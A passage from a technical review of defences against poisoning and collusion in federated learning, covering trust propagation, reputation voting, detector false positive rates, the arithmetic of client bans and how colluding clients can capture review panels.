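Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, tackled the same circular problem in file sharing, where malicious peers offered fake files. Each peer $i$ counts its good downloads from peer $j$ and subtracts the bad ones to get $s_{ij}$. It then divides its trust among the peers with positive totals:

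$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}$$

A peer's global trust $t_j$ is the trust it receives from others, weighted by their own global trust:

$$t_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i$$

The algorithm starts with equal trust for every peer and reapplies this formula until the values settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten repetitions.

With the votes in the table, H1 gets 10.8% of all trust and each colluder gets 2.4%. The other honest clients get about 21% to 22% each. H1 gets much more than the colluders because two well-trusted clients, H2 and H3, voted for it. C1's only supporters are C2, which has little trust to give, and H1, which divides its trust among six clients.

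The colluders could respond by voting for nobody except each other. Trust would then flow to them through H1 and never leave, so they would eventually hold all of it. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues send a fixed share $a$ of all trust back to a few pre-trusted peers at every step:

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i + a\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is peer $j$'s share of the pre-trust. If H4 is the only pre-trusted client and $a = 0.2$, each colluder ends up with 4.7% and H1 with 7.0%. This protection depends on choosing pre-trusted peers who are not colluding.

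Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers that acted independently. Even when the malicious peers made up 70% of the network, only about 10% of downloads were fake. About half of those were ordinary mistakes, which affected 5% of downloads even with no malicious peers. The simulation assumed the network calculated trust correctly. In the proposed distributed version, several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coordinated group with more than 40% of the network could falsify the results.

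EigenTrust also discards accusations, because it replaces negative totals with zero. A client that everyone accused therefore looks the same as one that nobody reviewed. This matters in a large federation, where most pairs of clients never review each other.

*ZTFed-MAS2S* (2025), a system for filling gaps in wind-power data, uses a similar calculation in federated learning. It derives trust edges from the similarity between clients' models, not from votes. It excludes clients whose trust falls far below the median.

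### Learning from positive and negative votes

A GNN could learn how much each kind of vote should count. An ordinary network that averages all neighbours would treat an accusation like an endorsement, so networks for signed graphs handle the two separately. A simple layer might be

$$h_j' = \rho\left(W_0 h_j + W_+\, m_j^{+} + W_-\, m_j^{-}\right)$$

where $m_j^+$ is the average of the numbers describing the clients that voted for $j$, and $m_j^-$ is the same for those that voted against. Similar terms can cover the votes that $j$ cast. With two layers, the effect of an accusation can depend on what others thought of the accuser. This resembles two steps of EigenTrust, but with learned weights and without discarding accusations.

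The averages don't show how many votes a client received, so the server should include the counts as features. It could also mark mutual approval as a separate kind of edge. Otherwise the network may learn that C1 has supporters and supports others, without detecting that C1 and C2 support each other.

Many signed-graph networks also use balance theory, the idea that a friend's friend is a friend and an enemy's enemy is a friend. In the example, C1 accuses H1 and H2 accuses C1, so the theory correctly implies that H1 and H2 are friends. But H4 accuses both H1 and C1, so the theory also implies that H1 and C1 are friends, which is wrong.

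*Trustworthiness-Driven Graph Convolutional Networks for Signed Network Embedding* (2023) presents TrustSGCN, which estimates how reliable such inferences are before using them. The tests used four networks in which people marked others as trusted or distrusted, or as friends or foes, including two from Bitcoin trading sites. The task was to predict whether a relation was positive or negative, not to find attackers.

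The main reason to combine the two approaches is that the server can add similarity between updates as another kind of edge. The honest votes on H1 are evenly split, so better weighting alone can't determine whether H1 is honest. If the colluders' updates are nearly identical and H1's resembles nobody else's, that is separate evidence against the colluders. Similarity may not help if H1 has an honest partner with the same unusual data, or if the colluders make their updates look different from each other.

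### Evidence from peer grading

Namanloo and colleagues built a network with separate nodes for people and their work. Edges carry the grades, and optional edges show who produced the work and who is friends with whom. The network learns from a small set of true grades that an instructor provides. In a federation, the people would be clients and the work would be their updates. The server could get its labels by testing some updates on its own clean data.

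The real-world test used four assignments from a course with 219 students. The network trained on the true grades of 20% of the submitted solutions and predicted the rest from peer grades. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row is a rough estimate calculated from the average grades in the paper.

| Method | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 | Assignment 4 |
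|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of peer grades | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.199 |
| Best other existing method | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.174 |
| Graph network | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.182 |
| Average, corrected for generosity | 0.174 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.177 |

The graph network was the only method that beat the plain average every time, but unlike the average, it learned from true grades. Students' grades were 0.05 to 0.09 too high on average. Subtracting this bias from every average would probably have given lower errors than the graph network on all four assignments. The server needs only a few true grades to estimate the bias, so the network's advantage may come from the true grades rather than the graph.

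Namanloo and colleagues also simulated 500 people who gave their friends top grades and graded everyone else fairly. The graph network handled this bias better than the other methods as friendships became more common. Unlike C1 and C2, the simulated friends did not falsely accuse outsiders. In a federation, the server also wouldn't normally have data on which clients are friends.

If the server has no real labels, it can train the network on simulated attackers. In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) tried this with a neural network that combines the predictions of clients' finished models. During training, they repeatedly chose different clients to corrupt. The order of the clients doesn't affect the combining network's output, which greatly reduces the number of cases it has to learn. A GNN can also be made insensitive to client order.

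Four of the 17 clients in the tests were malicious. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, this training raised accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 47.4% to 65.1%. Adding a trimmed mean to the untrained defence gave slightly higher accuracy, 67.0%, and combining the training with the trimmed mean gave 68.0%. Tests of a learned vote detector should therefore compare it with simple robust rules.

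### Weighting voters by their record

Some systems without a GNN already give participants different voting power. *FedQV* (2024) uses quadratic voting to merge clients' models. Casting $v$ votes on one question requires $v^2$ credits, so 100 credits allow ten votes and 400 allow only twenty. One participant therefore needs a lot of credits to dominate. FedQV's votes are bids, not verdicts on other clients' updates. According to its abstract, it resists poisoning better than existing methods, and basing each client's budget on its reputation improves the results further. *Strengthening Privacy in Robust Federated Learning through Secure Aggregation* (Chu, İşler and Laoutaris, 2024) describes FedQV as a replacement for plain averaging that works through a kind of tax.

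Under quadratic voting, a client can gain votes by splitting itself into several identities. One client with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a question, but four clients with 25 credits each can cast twenty. Dhasade and colleagues point out that robust voting schemes, including FedQV, typically assume fixed identities or some control over training.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses a participant's record more directly. At least three evaluators test each update on different parts of a public dataset, and the majority decides whether it improves the model. The system then updates the sender's totals of good and bad outcomes:

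$$\alpha \leftarrow 0.95\,\alpha + o, \qquad \beta \leftarrow 0.95\,\beta + (1-o), \qquad r = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The outcome $o$ is 1 for a good update and 0 for a bad one. Both totals start at 1, so a newcomer's reputation $r$ is 0.5. All evaluators' votes count equally at this stage. Reputation affects voting only later, when participants vote on whether to accept the merged model. Acceptance requires voters who hold at least 67% of the eligible participants' total reputation.

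Voting power therefore depends on how well a participant trains rather than how well it votes. A colluder that trained honestly would gain full weight for its false votes. A separate test flags participants with suspiciously similar voting patterns and lowers their reputations, but honest voters who judge correctly also agree. In the seven-client example, H4 and H5 vote identically on everyone they both review, just as C1 and C2 do.

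The 1,000-node experiment had 200 nodes that trained and 800 that mainly voted and passed on messages. With 20% of participants reversing their updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.6%, compared with 71.4% for the best decentralised alternative. These figures come from single runs, and the paper calls the difference modest. Reputation helped more when it was used to choose which nodes trained. With a fifth of the candidates unreliable, 91.9% of rounds succeeded under selection that included reputation, compared with about 83% under selection based only on hardware and 71.8% under random selection.

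In another test, an attacker added 300 fake identities to 1,000 honest nodes. The network made the right decision about merged models 84.2% of the time when votes were weighted by reputation, compared with 62.8% when each identity had to solve a computational puzzle and 47.6% when voting power depended on a fixed stake. The paper describes the fake identities as 30% of the network, but 300 out of 1,300 is 23%. If every fake identity had a reputation of 0.5 and every honest node had 0.85, the fake identities would hold 15% of the voting power. However, the paper doesn't explain how the 800 nodes that never train would earn a reputation of 0.85.

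The reported reputations also don't fit the formula. Honest nodes ended above 0.85, while nodes that sent wrong updates 40% of the time fell below 0.40. Since those nodes behaved correctly the other 60% of the time, they should have passed at least 51% of their tests and ended above 0.5.

### Checking reports against direct experience

*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) describes DMTT, a system for mobile devices that exchange models without a server. Devices tell each other who is connected to whom, and they judge their peers by the accuracy of these reports because attackers may lie. Each device keeps totals of each peer's confirmed and contradicted reports, much like the reputation totals in OpenCLAW-Nexus. A report counts for more if its source is trusted and if fewer devices relayed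 it.

A device can check some reports itself. If peer $j$ sends device $i$ a message, then $j$'s list of neighbours should include $i$. If it doesn't, device $i$ can tell that the list is false without relying on other devices. A server could check votes in a similar way by giving reviewers some updates of its own that it knows to be good or bad, then weighting each reviewer by how accurately it votes on them. This wouldn't catch a colluder who votes honestly on everything except its accomplices' updates.

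DMTT is also supposed to limit peers that alternate between true and false reports, by reducing trust when the evidence is uncertain. With the published settings, this reduction would rarely, if ever, apply, because it starts when the uncertainty exceeds 0.3, and after regular contact the uncertainty can't exceed about 0.15. A peer that lies half the time would have a trust score of about 0.5, well above the cut-off of 0.25.

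Vaishnav and colleagues simulated 100 devices that learned to recognise physical activities from sensor data. Between 10% and 80% of the devices were malicious. The malicious devices left honest ones out of their neighbour lists and sent models with large amounts of random noise. When 30% of the devices were malicious, the average trust score was 0.986 for honest devices and 0.012 for malicious ones. The malicious devices' models had no influence on honest devices in any run.

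The paper says DMTT did at least as well as training alone at every share of attackers. On UCI-HAR, its own figures contradict this:

| Malicious devices | DMTT | Training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 88.0% to 90.7% | 91.9% to 92.2% |
| 80% | 90.8% | 92.7% |

The attack was also easy to detect without trust in reports. DMTT rejects models more than five times as large as the device's own, and the added noise was probably enough to fail this check. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much the reports' reliability contributed.

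### How to test the combination

To find out whether votes and a GNN work better together, researchers could record all updates and votes from the same training runs and give them to several detectors:

| Detector | Information it gets | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | Votes | The value of weighting voters |
| EigenTrust or joint estimates | Votes and who cast them | The value of learning the weights |
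| GNN without votes | Updates and their similarities | The value of adding votes |
| Plain neural network | The same as the full GNN, with summaries of each client's voters and neighbours | The value of message passing |
| GNN with shuffled votes | As below, but with voters' identities mixed up | The value of knowing who voted for whom |
| Full GNN | Votes, updates and similarities | |

In the shuffled version, each client keeps its number of votes for and against, but the votes come from different voters. If this version detects attackers as well as the full GNN, only the counts matter. The plain network must get the same information as the full GNN, which was not the case in the 6G study by Ye and colleagues. All detectors should also get the same labelled examples, which the simple detectors can use to set their cut-offs.

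The attackers should lie in their votes as well as send harmful updates, and some tests should use attacks that were absent from the GNN's training data. Some honest clients should have unusual data, like H1. Researchers could set every detector to flag the same share of honest clients, for example 1%, and compare how many attackers each one catches. With ten attackers per run, improving from 85% to 90% means catching one more attacker every two runs, so a convincing test would need dozens of runs.

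## How often are honest participants accused?

In the last voting example, H1 was honest, yet two honest reviewers voted against it because its data were unusual. Real clients can be wrongly accused for the same reason, and a ban makes the mistake permanent.

### Why honest clients look guilty

A client may hold classes that no other client has. If only one hospital treats a certain skin disease, its update moves the model in a direction that no other update does. Reviewers with no cases of the disease in their data see no benefit from that update.

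Honest clients with small datasets can look suspicious because chance affects their updates more. An average over 30 patients has about 2.6 times the random error of an average over 199. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained models on real hospital datasets of about these sizes. Among four heart clinics, the Swiss clinic had 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. With no attackers present, the median gave it about half of an equal share of influence. But among six sources of skin images, the median discounted the largest source most heavily, although it held 53% of the training data. A server therefore can't protect honest clients just by adjusting for small datasets.

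Labels may also be wrong by accident. *BRFID* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection with three clients, flips some of one client's labels. The accuracy of that client's model drops further with each increase in the share of flipped labels, and the paper treats this drop as the sign of an attacker. A hospital that had mixed up two diagnosis codes would presumably show the same drop. Discarding the hospital's update would be right, but banning the hospital would be wrong because correcting the codes would solve the problem.

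### Giving rejected models a second test

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious*, designed a defence for clients with rare classes. It combines a filter with a vote:

1. The server adds up the squared distances from each client's model to all the others. It averages the $K$ models with the smallest totals and sets the rest aside.
2. All participants test the rejected models on their own test data. A participant votes for a model if it is at least as accurate as the shared model.
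3. Models with more than half of the votes return to the average. A network trained by reinforcement learning sets their weights, with gains in accuracy as its reward.

Training continues during the vote, so a readmitted model may be a few rounds old.

Of the ten participants in the experiments, seven were ordinary, two were malicious, and one was the only participant with training images of a certain class, such as the digit 0 in MNIST. The filter kept five models. The table shows the percentage of ordinary, rare-data and malicious models that entered the average on MNIST. FLAME is the clustering defence that also did badly in the FedGraph tests.

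| Attack | Multi-Krum | FLAME | Filter and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 71 / 0 / 0 | 87 / 0 / 0 | 85 / 99 / 0 |
| "A little is enough" | 65 / 0 / 22 | 82 / 0 / 19 | 82 / 76 / 9 |
| Min-max | 67 / 0 / 17 | 80 / 0 / 29 | 91 / 74 / 10 |
| Tailored to the aggregation rule | 62 / 0 / 35 | 78 / 0 / 30 | 88 / 64 / 15 |

Multi-Krum and FLAME never used the rare-data client's model, and their shared models couldn't recognise its class. The vote readmitted most of that client's models and let in fewer malicious ones. Under label flipping, overall accuracy with the vote was about 7% higher than with Multi-Krum on MNIST and 8% higher on CIFAR-10.

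The set-up helped, however, because each participant's test data included examples of every class from a small outside dataset. This gave the voters zeros to test on, without which most could not have noticed the benefit. For a rare disease, such examples may be hard to find. The malicious participants also voted at random instead of supporting each other. And participants vote only on rejected models, so a malicious model that resembles the majority can pass the filter untested.

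### Limits on any detector

Suppose five of six clients send the number 0 and the sixth sends 6. The correct average is 1 if the sixth client is honest and 0 if it is an attacker. The server receives the same six numbers in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a similar group of six in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*. They remove no clients, because removal may reduce accuracy when clients' data differ and nobody is attacking.

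More rounds don't help if the attacker keeps sending what an honest client with unusual data would send.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, present a theorem that puts numbers on this limit. It measures the differences between honest clients with two constants, $G$ and $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\lVert\nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2$$

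$H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $L_H$ is the honest average. $G$ covers the differences that remain when the model is already the best one for the honest clients as a whole. $B$ covers differences that grow as the model moves away from that point. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, there are cases in which every training method ends with

$$\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2 \ge \frac{G^2}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

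A perfect result would be zero. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the minimum is $G^2/12$ if $B = 0$ and $G^2/4$ if $B^2 = 2$. At $B^2 = 3$, the denominator reaches zero and no method can offer any guarantee.

The theorem also covers methods that first look for attackers and then train without them. If a detector could always find every attacker, such a method would have no error, which the theorem rules out. So no detector can find every attacker in every case, though many real datasets may be easier than the worst case.

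Other proofs resemble the six-client example. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems with different best models for which a robust aggregation rule can return the same result. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) shows that two honest participants with different losses are enough to make some error unavoidable. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) points out that robustness is impossible if there is no limit on how much honest clients differ. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that when honest clients are nearly alike, an attacker can't deviate without standing out.

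### Using knowledge of how honest clients differ

A server can better distinguish honest clients from attackers if it knows how honest clients are likely to differ. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a form of federated learning that gives struggling clients more influence. Each client multiplies its update by its loss, so an honest client with a high loss sends a large update, much like an attacker who scales up a malicious one.

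In their method, the server holds 20 labelled examples per class and calculates the update that each class alone would produce. An honest client's update should be roughly a weighted sum of these updates, with no negative weights. An update from a client with mostly rare classes still fits this description, but a reversed update usually doesn't. The server first rejects updates whose weights add up to an implausibly large total, then those that fit worst, until it has rejected a fixed number overall.

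In the tests, ten honest and four malicious clients sent updates in each round, and the server rejected four of the updates. The table compares FUSE with H-nobs, which rejects long updates. For each method, it shows what percentage of the honest updates with the highest losses (the top fifth) were rejected, then what percentage of the malicious updates were. Both percentages are averaged over seven attacks.

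| | H-nobs | FUSE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35 / 63 | 0.2 / 99 |
| MNIST | 36 / 61 | 2 / 96 |
| EMNIST | 24 / 66 | 0 / 99.8 |
| AG News | 22 / 69 | 10 / 86 |

The AG News average does not show that FUSE failed completely under one attack, "a little is enough". It caught no malicious updates, so all four rejections in each round were of honest clients. The figures imply that these rejections included 68% of the highest-loss updates, and that FUSE made no such errors under the other six attacks.

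Sun and colleagues also built an attack that stays within the range of honest mixtures. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% in a clean run to 65.6%. They conclude that their two tests can't identify such an update as malicious. Their guarantee also assumes that clients differ only in their mix of classes, so it would not protect a hospital whose scanner makes the same disease look different.

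### FedReview's flags in a clean round

At its default setting of $k = 1$, FedReview rejects about a quarter of updates even when nobody is attacking, if honest losses are spread evenly around the median. The share depends on the cut-off, $\mu + k\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the median loss and $\sigma$ is the median distance from it.

Zheng and colleagues call $\sigma$ a robust standard deviation, but for a bell curve it is only about 0.67 standard deviations. Statisticians usually multiply it by 1.48 to correct for this, and FedReview doesn't. For losses that follow a bell curve, the rule would flag these shares of honest updates:

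| $k$ | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2% |

The setting of 0.5 is the one that helped when 30% of participants were attackers. Real losses may also have a long tail of high values; with an exponential distribution, for example, the share at $k = 1$ is 31%.

In runs without attackers, FedReview rejected two or three of the ten updates each round, yet its accuracy was never more than about 0.6 points below plain averaging. The remaining updates contain much the same information as all ten, and a rejection doesn't count against a client in the next round. Zheng and colleagues suggest that dropping poor honest updates may even help. Rejection does more harm if it falls on the same clients every round, because the model then never learns from their data. If those data are rare, overall accuracy may barely reflect the harm.

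Each client trained in about ten of the 100 rounds. If the server kept flags from round to round and banned any client with three, and flags fell on honest clients at random, it would expel 47% of honest clients after ten appearances and 99.9% after 40.

### The arithmetic of bans

Even a much better detector makes a three-flag rule dangerous. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of honest updates, independently each time. An honest client that takes part 40 times can expect two flags, and its chance of three or more is

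$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{40}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,40-j} \approx 32\%$$

After 100 appearances, the chance is 88%. A fixed limit on flags therefore puts clients that take part often at a disadvantage. A hospital that joins every round reaches the limit long before a phone that rarely joins.

The server could require eight flags in 40 appearances instead. An honest client's chance of a ban then falls to 0.07%, while an attacker that the detector flags 80% of the time reaches eight flags after about ten rounds.

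The share of bans that are wrongful also depends on the number of attackers. The table assumes 100 clients with 40 appearances each and a rule that catches every attacker.

| Attackers | Wrongful bans, three flags | Wrongful bans, eight flags |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 86% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 97% | 7% |

With ten attackers, the three-flag rule expels all ten along with 29 honest clients. It expels 32 honest clients when there is only one attacker, which it also removes.

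The stricter eight-flag rule helps only if the errors are independent. In the earlier example, all the wrong flags fell on the same five of 80 honest clients, so the three-flag rule would ban about 6% of honest clients instead of 32%. But these clients have the rarest data, and the eight-flag rule would still ban almost all of them.

Some methods also reject a fixed number of updates whether or not there are attackers. Sun and colleagues kept FUSE's limit at four while reducing the number of attackers from four to zero. Accuracy barely changed, but the honest influence remaining after screening fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. With ten honest clients and no attackers, four rejections per round amount to a false positive rate of 40%.

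### False positive rates across the studies

Dou and colleagues tested nine detectors without any attackers. Every flag in such a test is wrong, so the false positive rate is one minus the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FLAME flagged 43% of honest clients in an average round and FLDetector flagged 35%. SafeFL-CL, the version of Dou and colleagues' own method that clusters clients by loss, flagged none.

FLDetector flagged only about 5% of honest clients under one untargeted attack, once the apparently swapped columns are corrected. The rate is probably low because FLDetector divides clients into two groups, and attackers can fill one of them. When there are no attackers, any split divides honest clients.

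One result in the same table looks impossible. SafeFL-ML, the other version, flags every client whose loss is above the median, which should be about half of all clients. With no attackers, its accuracy should therefore be about 50%, but the table lists 94%. The study's other figures therefore need some caution.

The next table lists rates from the studies discussed so far. "Update" means one client's contribution to one round, even where a study calls this a client. Rates marked "calculated" follow from other published figures or from the rule itself.

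| Method | Unit | Honest items flagged | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFFLE (Andreina and colleagues) | Merged model | 0–2.9% | CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, quorum of 5 |
| FedReview (Zheng and colleagues) | Update | About 25%, calculated | No attackers, $k = 1$ |
| Filter and vote (Jiang and colleagues) | Update | 12–19%, calculated | MNIST, four attacks |
| FIDELIS (Carney and colleagues) | Update | Over 20%, calculated | Cats and dogs, 25% attackers |
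| FUSE (Sun and colleagues) | Update, highest-loss fifth only | 0–10% | Four datasets, seven attacks |
| SafeFL-CL (Dou and colleagues) | Update | 0% | CIFAR-10, no attackers |
| FLAME, tested by Dou and colleagues | Update | 43% | CIFAR-10, no attackers |
| FLDetector, tested by Dou and colleagues | Update | 35% | CIFAR-10, no attackers |
| G2uardFL (Yu and colleagues) | Update | 2–8%, calculated | CIFAR-10 and MNIST |
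| FedGraph (Chen, Xu and colleagues) | Update | 2.3–11.6% | Ten clients, four attackers or one |
| FLDetector (Zhang and colleagues) | Client | 0–20% | FEMNIST, 28% attackers |
| FLDetector, tested by Jia and colleagues | Client | 4–100% | Three image datasets, 20% attackers |
| FLForensics (Jia and colleagues) | Client | 0–3.8% | Main tests, mostly 20% attackers |
| Graph attention network (Sharma and Marchang) | Client | 0% | FEMNIST, sign flipping |

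These rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the attacks, the data and the consequences of a mistake all differ. The three sets of results for FLDetector also show how much a rate can depend on who runs the test.

The papers on FedReview, G2uardFL and Gauntlet report no false positive rate, and the main results for FedCut don't include one either. The papers on RepuNet and FLARE report only F1 scores, which can't show how many honest clients were affected.

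### Reducing influence instead of banning

Malkani's experiments show how much a wrongful ban can reduce accuracy. In one test, when the heart clinics trained without Cleveland, which held 41% of the training data, the other clinics' accuracy fell by 1.9 points with clinics weighted by dataset size and by 8.2 points with clinics weighted equally. The excluded clinic may lose far more. Depending on the aggregation rule, staying out lowered a clinic's accuracy by up to 34 points on its own heart patients, and by up to 42 points in the skin-image group.

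A milder response is to limit how far any client can move the model. Centered clipping starts from a reference update $v$ and repeatedly adjusts it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\Delta_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the client's weight. An update within distance $\tau$ of the reference counts fully. An update at distance $5\tau$ keeps its direction, but only a fifth of its deviation from the reference counts. An honest client with unusual data therefore still has some influence, and nobody has to decide whether it is malicious.

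With equal weights and no attackers, Malkani found that clipping scored within 0.2 points of plain averaging on breast-cancer survival and skin images, and 2.5 points higher on heart disease. The Swiss clinic still lost about a third of its influence in heart-disease runs without attackers. When a large clinic attacked, clipping limited the damage to between 1 and 3 points on heart disease and skin images, not counting the loss of that clinic's honest data. On breast cancer the damage was 8.7 points, compared with 18.8 for plain averaging. Malkani set $\tau$ using the distances of honest updates, which a server under attack would have to estimate.

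Other forms of down-weighting can hurt minorities more. In one of Malkani's attacks on the heart data, the malicious clinic stayed within one standard deviation of the honest average. The worst-served honest clinic lost about 0.3 points under plain averaging and 9.5 under the median.

When clients have small datasets, a server could instead move uncertain contributions towards the others. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking One-Shot Federated Graph Learning*, do this with each client's average features for a class. The fewer examples a client has, the more its average moves towards its peers' mean. If only one client has a class, its average stays as it is, which protects rare data. They did not test the method against attackers, who could exploit this rule by inventing a class or overstating the size of their datasets.

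### Probation and re-testing

Probation gives a suspected client time to clear itself. Suppose three flags lead to 20 probation rounds, in which the server tests the client's updates but leaves them out of the model. The server bans the client only if it gets five more flags during probation. At a 5% error rate, an honest client has a 32% chance of entering probation and then about a 0.3% chance of failing it, so a ban after 40 appearances is about as unlikely as under the eight-flag rule. An attacker could pass by behaving honestly for 20 rounds, but it would do no harm in that time.

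The evidence for probation is indirect. FLARE's graded weights improved accuracy under attack, which supports a gradual response, but that test didn't measure how many wrongly suspected clients recover.

The evidence for re-testing is more direct. The second test in the filter-and-vote framework readmitted most of the rare-data client's models, probably because it measured accuracy, whereas the filter had measured distance. A second panel that repeats the first test would help less, because an honest client with rare data will probably fail twice if both panels hold the same ordinary data. If the panels' errors were independent and each wrongly flagged 5% of honest updates, both would flag only 0.25%, and the chance of three double flags in 40 appearances would be about 0.01%. However, if each panel caught 80% of attacks, both would catch only 64%.

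The second panel should therefore include reviewers who have examples of the rare class. The server can't see who has them, and if it relies on clients to report this, an attacker's accomplices can claim to have them and join the panel.

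## What can colluding participants do?

Getting an accomplice onto a review panel is one form of collusion. Malicious participants can coordinate the updates they send, the votes they cast, or both.

Attackers who coordinate can each scale their updates less. In the earlier example of model replacement among ten clients, a lone attacker multiplied its update by ten, while five attackers need only double theirs. This makes each update less conspicuous, but it also gives the server five nearly identical updates, a pattern FedCut is designed to detect.

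Colluders can coordinate their votes to clear each other's updates or accuse honest clients. If the server weights votes by each voter's record, colluders can also behave well at first so that their later false votes count for more.

### How often do colluders control a panel?

Suppose the server draws ten reviewers at random from a large population in which 20% of clients are malicious. The chance that colluders hold at least six of the ten seats is

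$$\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,10-j} \approx 0.6\%$$

The server draws a new panel every round, so a small chance of capture per round becomes about a 47% chance of at least one captured panel over 100 rounds. The table shows the chance per round, then the chance of at least one capture in 100 rounds, both in per cent.

| Reviewers | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious |
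|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 / 47 | 4.7 / 99 | 17 / over 99.9 |
| 20 | 0.06 / 5 | 1.7 / 82 | 13 / over 99.9 |
| 50 | below 0.001 / below 0.01 | 0.09 / 9 | 5.7 / 99.7 |

Larger panels help a great deal when attackers are far from a majority, and much less when they are close to one.

Zheng and colleagues state that with ten reviewers and 20% malicious clients, FedReview has a probability of over 99% that at least half of the reviewers are honest. This is correct, but it covers a single round and counts a five-five tie as safe. Colluders make up at least half of the reviewers in 3.3% of rounds, so 96% of 100-round runs would include at least one such round.

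Six lying reviewers on a FedReview panel of ten also control the median count, so they can make the server discard all eight honest updates and keep two poisoned ones. With $\lambda = 5$, the model then moves about five steps backwards. The lying reviewers in the experiments falsified their rankings, but Zheng and colleagues don't mention false counts.

FedReview still did well with 20% malicious clients. With exactly 100 clients, as in most of its tests, the chance of a capture is slightly lower, at 0.4% per round and 33% per run. The model also has time to recover from an untargeted attack unless the attack comes near the end of training. With 30% malicious clients, a run would include about four captured rounds. These may be part of the reason FedReview broke down, but they can't be the whole reason, because stricter reviewing restored much of the accuracy without changing who sat on the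 panels.

### Committees that choose their successors

When a committee's scores decide who sits on the next one, attackers who gain a majority once can keep it permanently. Li and colleagues consider malicious nodes that train honestly until they hold more than half of the seats in the blockchain committee scheme. If all nodes perform equally well, electing the best performers protects against this attack no better than choosing members at random.

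Suppose 20 of 100 clients collude and win six of the ten seats on the panel. They now control the median score, so they can give top scores to the 14 colluders who are training, and ten of these take every seat in the next round. After that, two teams of ten can alternate. If colluders have a 0.6% chance of capturing the panel each round, they would control an average of 26% of the rounds in a 100-round run, compared with 0.6% if the server drew a fresh random panel each round.

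CMFL elects its next committee from the middle of the ranking, where Che and colleagues expect few attackers. But one dishonest committee member can push any client's score close to zero, which changes who is in the middle. If eight honest clients rank above two attackers and the dishonest member pushes five of the honest ones to the bottom, the attackers move up from ninth and tenth place to fourth and fifth. Both can then be elected to the next committee, and the fourth-place update enters the average because CMFL accepts the top 40%.

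Later designs still use this kind of election. *Blockchain-Empowered Cyber-Secure Federated Learning for Trustworthy Edge Computing* (2024) picks each committee using trust scores from the previous round. *Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain* (2022) favors nodes with larger deposits. This makes it harder for an attacker with many identities but little money to win seats, but a rich attacker can buy them.

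*DICE* (2026), a system for customising pretrained models, instead draws a new random committee to vote on a disputed task. Malicious validators could keep forcing new elections, so the system limits the number per task and pauses the work when a task reaches that limit. Colluders who can keep a dispute going may therefore be able to stop the work even if they can't corrupt the result.

### False praise and false accusation

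In BlockFLow, all participants score each other's models, so there is no smaller panel for colluders to take over. Mugunthan and colleagues consider an extreme case in which colluders give each other's models 1.0 and all other models 0. As long as colluders are a minority, each model's median score lies between the lowest and highest scores it received from honest participants. They conclude that colluders can't materially affect the scores.

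That conclusion depends on honest voters agreeing. Suppose five honest voters with different data give a model 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The median is 0.7. Four colluders can lower it to 0.5 by all voting 0, or raise it to 0.9 by all voting 1.0.

BlockFLow's penalty for straying from the median would punish scores of 0, but the colluders can get the same result by reporting 0.45. They are then only 0.05 from the new median, so their evaluator rating is 0.82, while the honest voter who reported 0.9 gets 0.11. Colluders who choose their false scores carefully can therefore lower honest voters' ratings more than their own. Mugunthan and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because its colluders only praised each other, with perfect scores.

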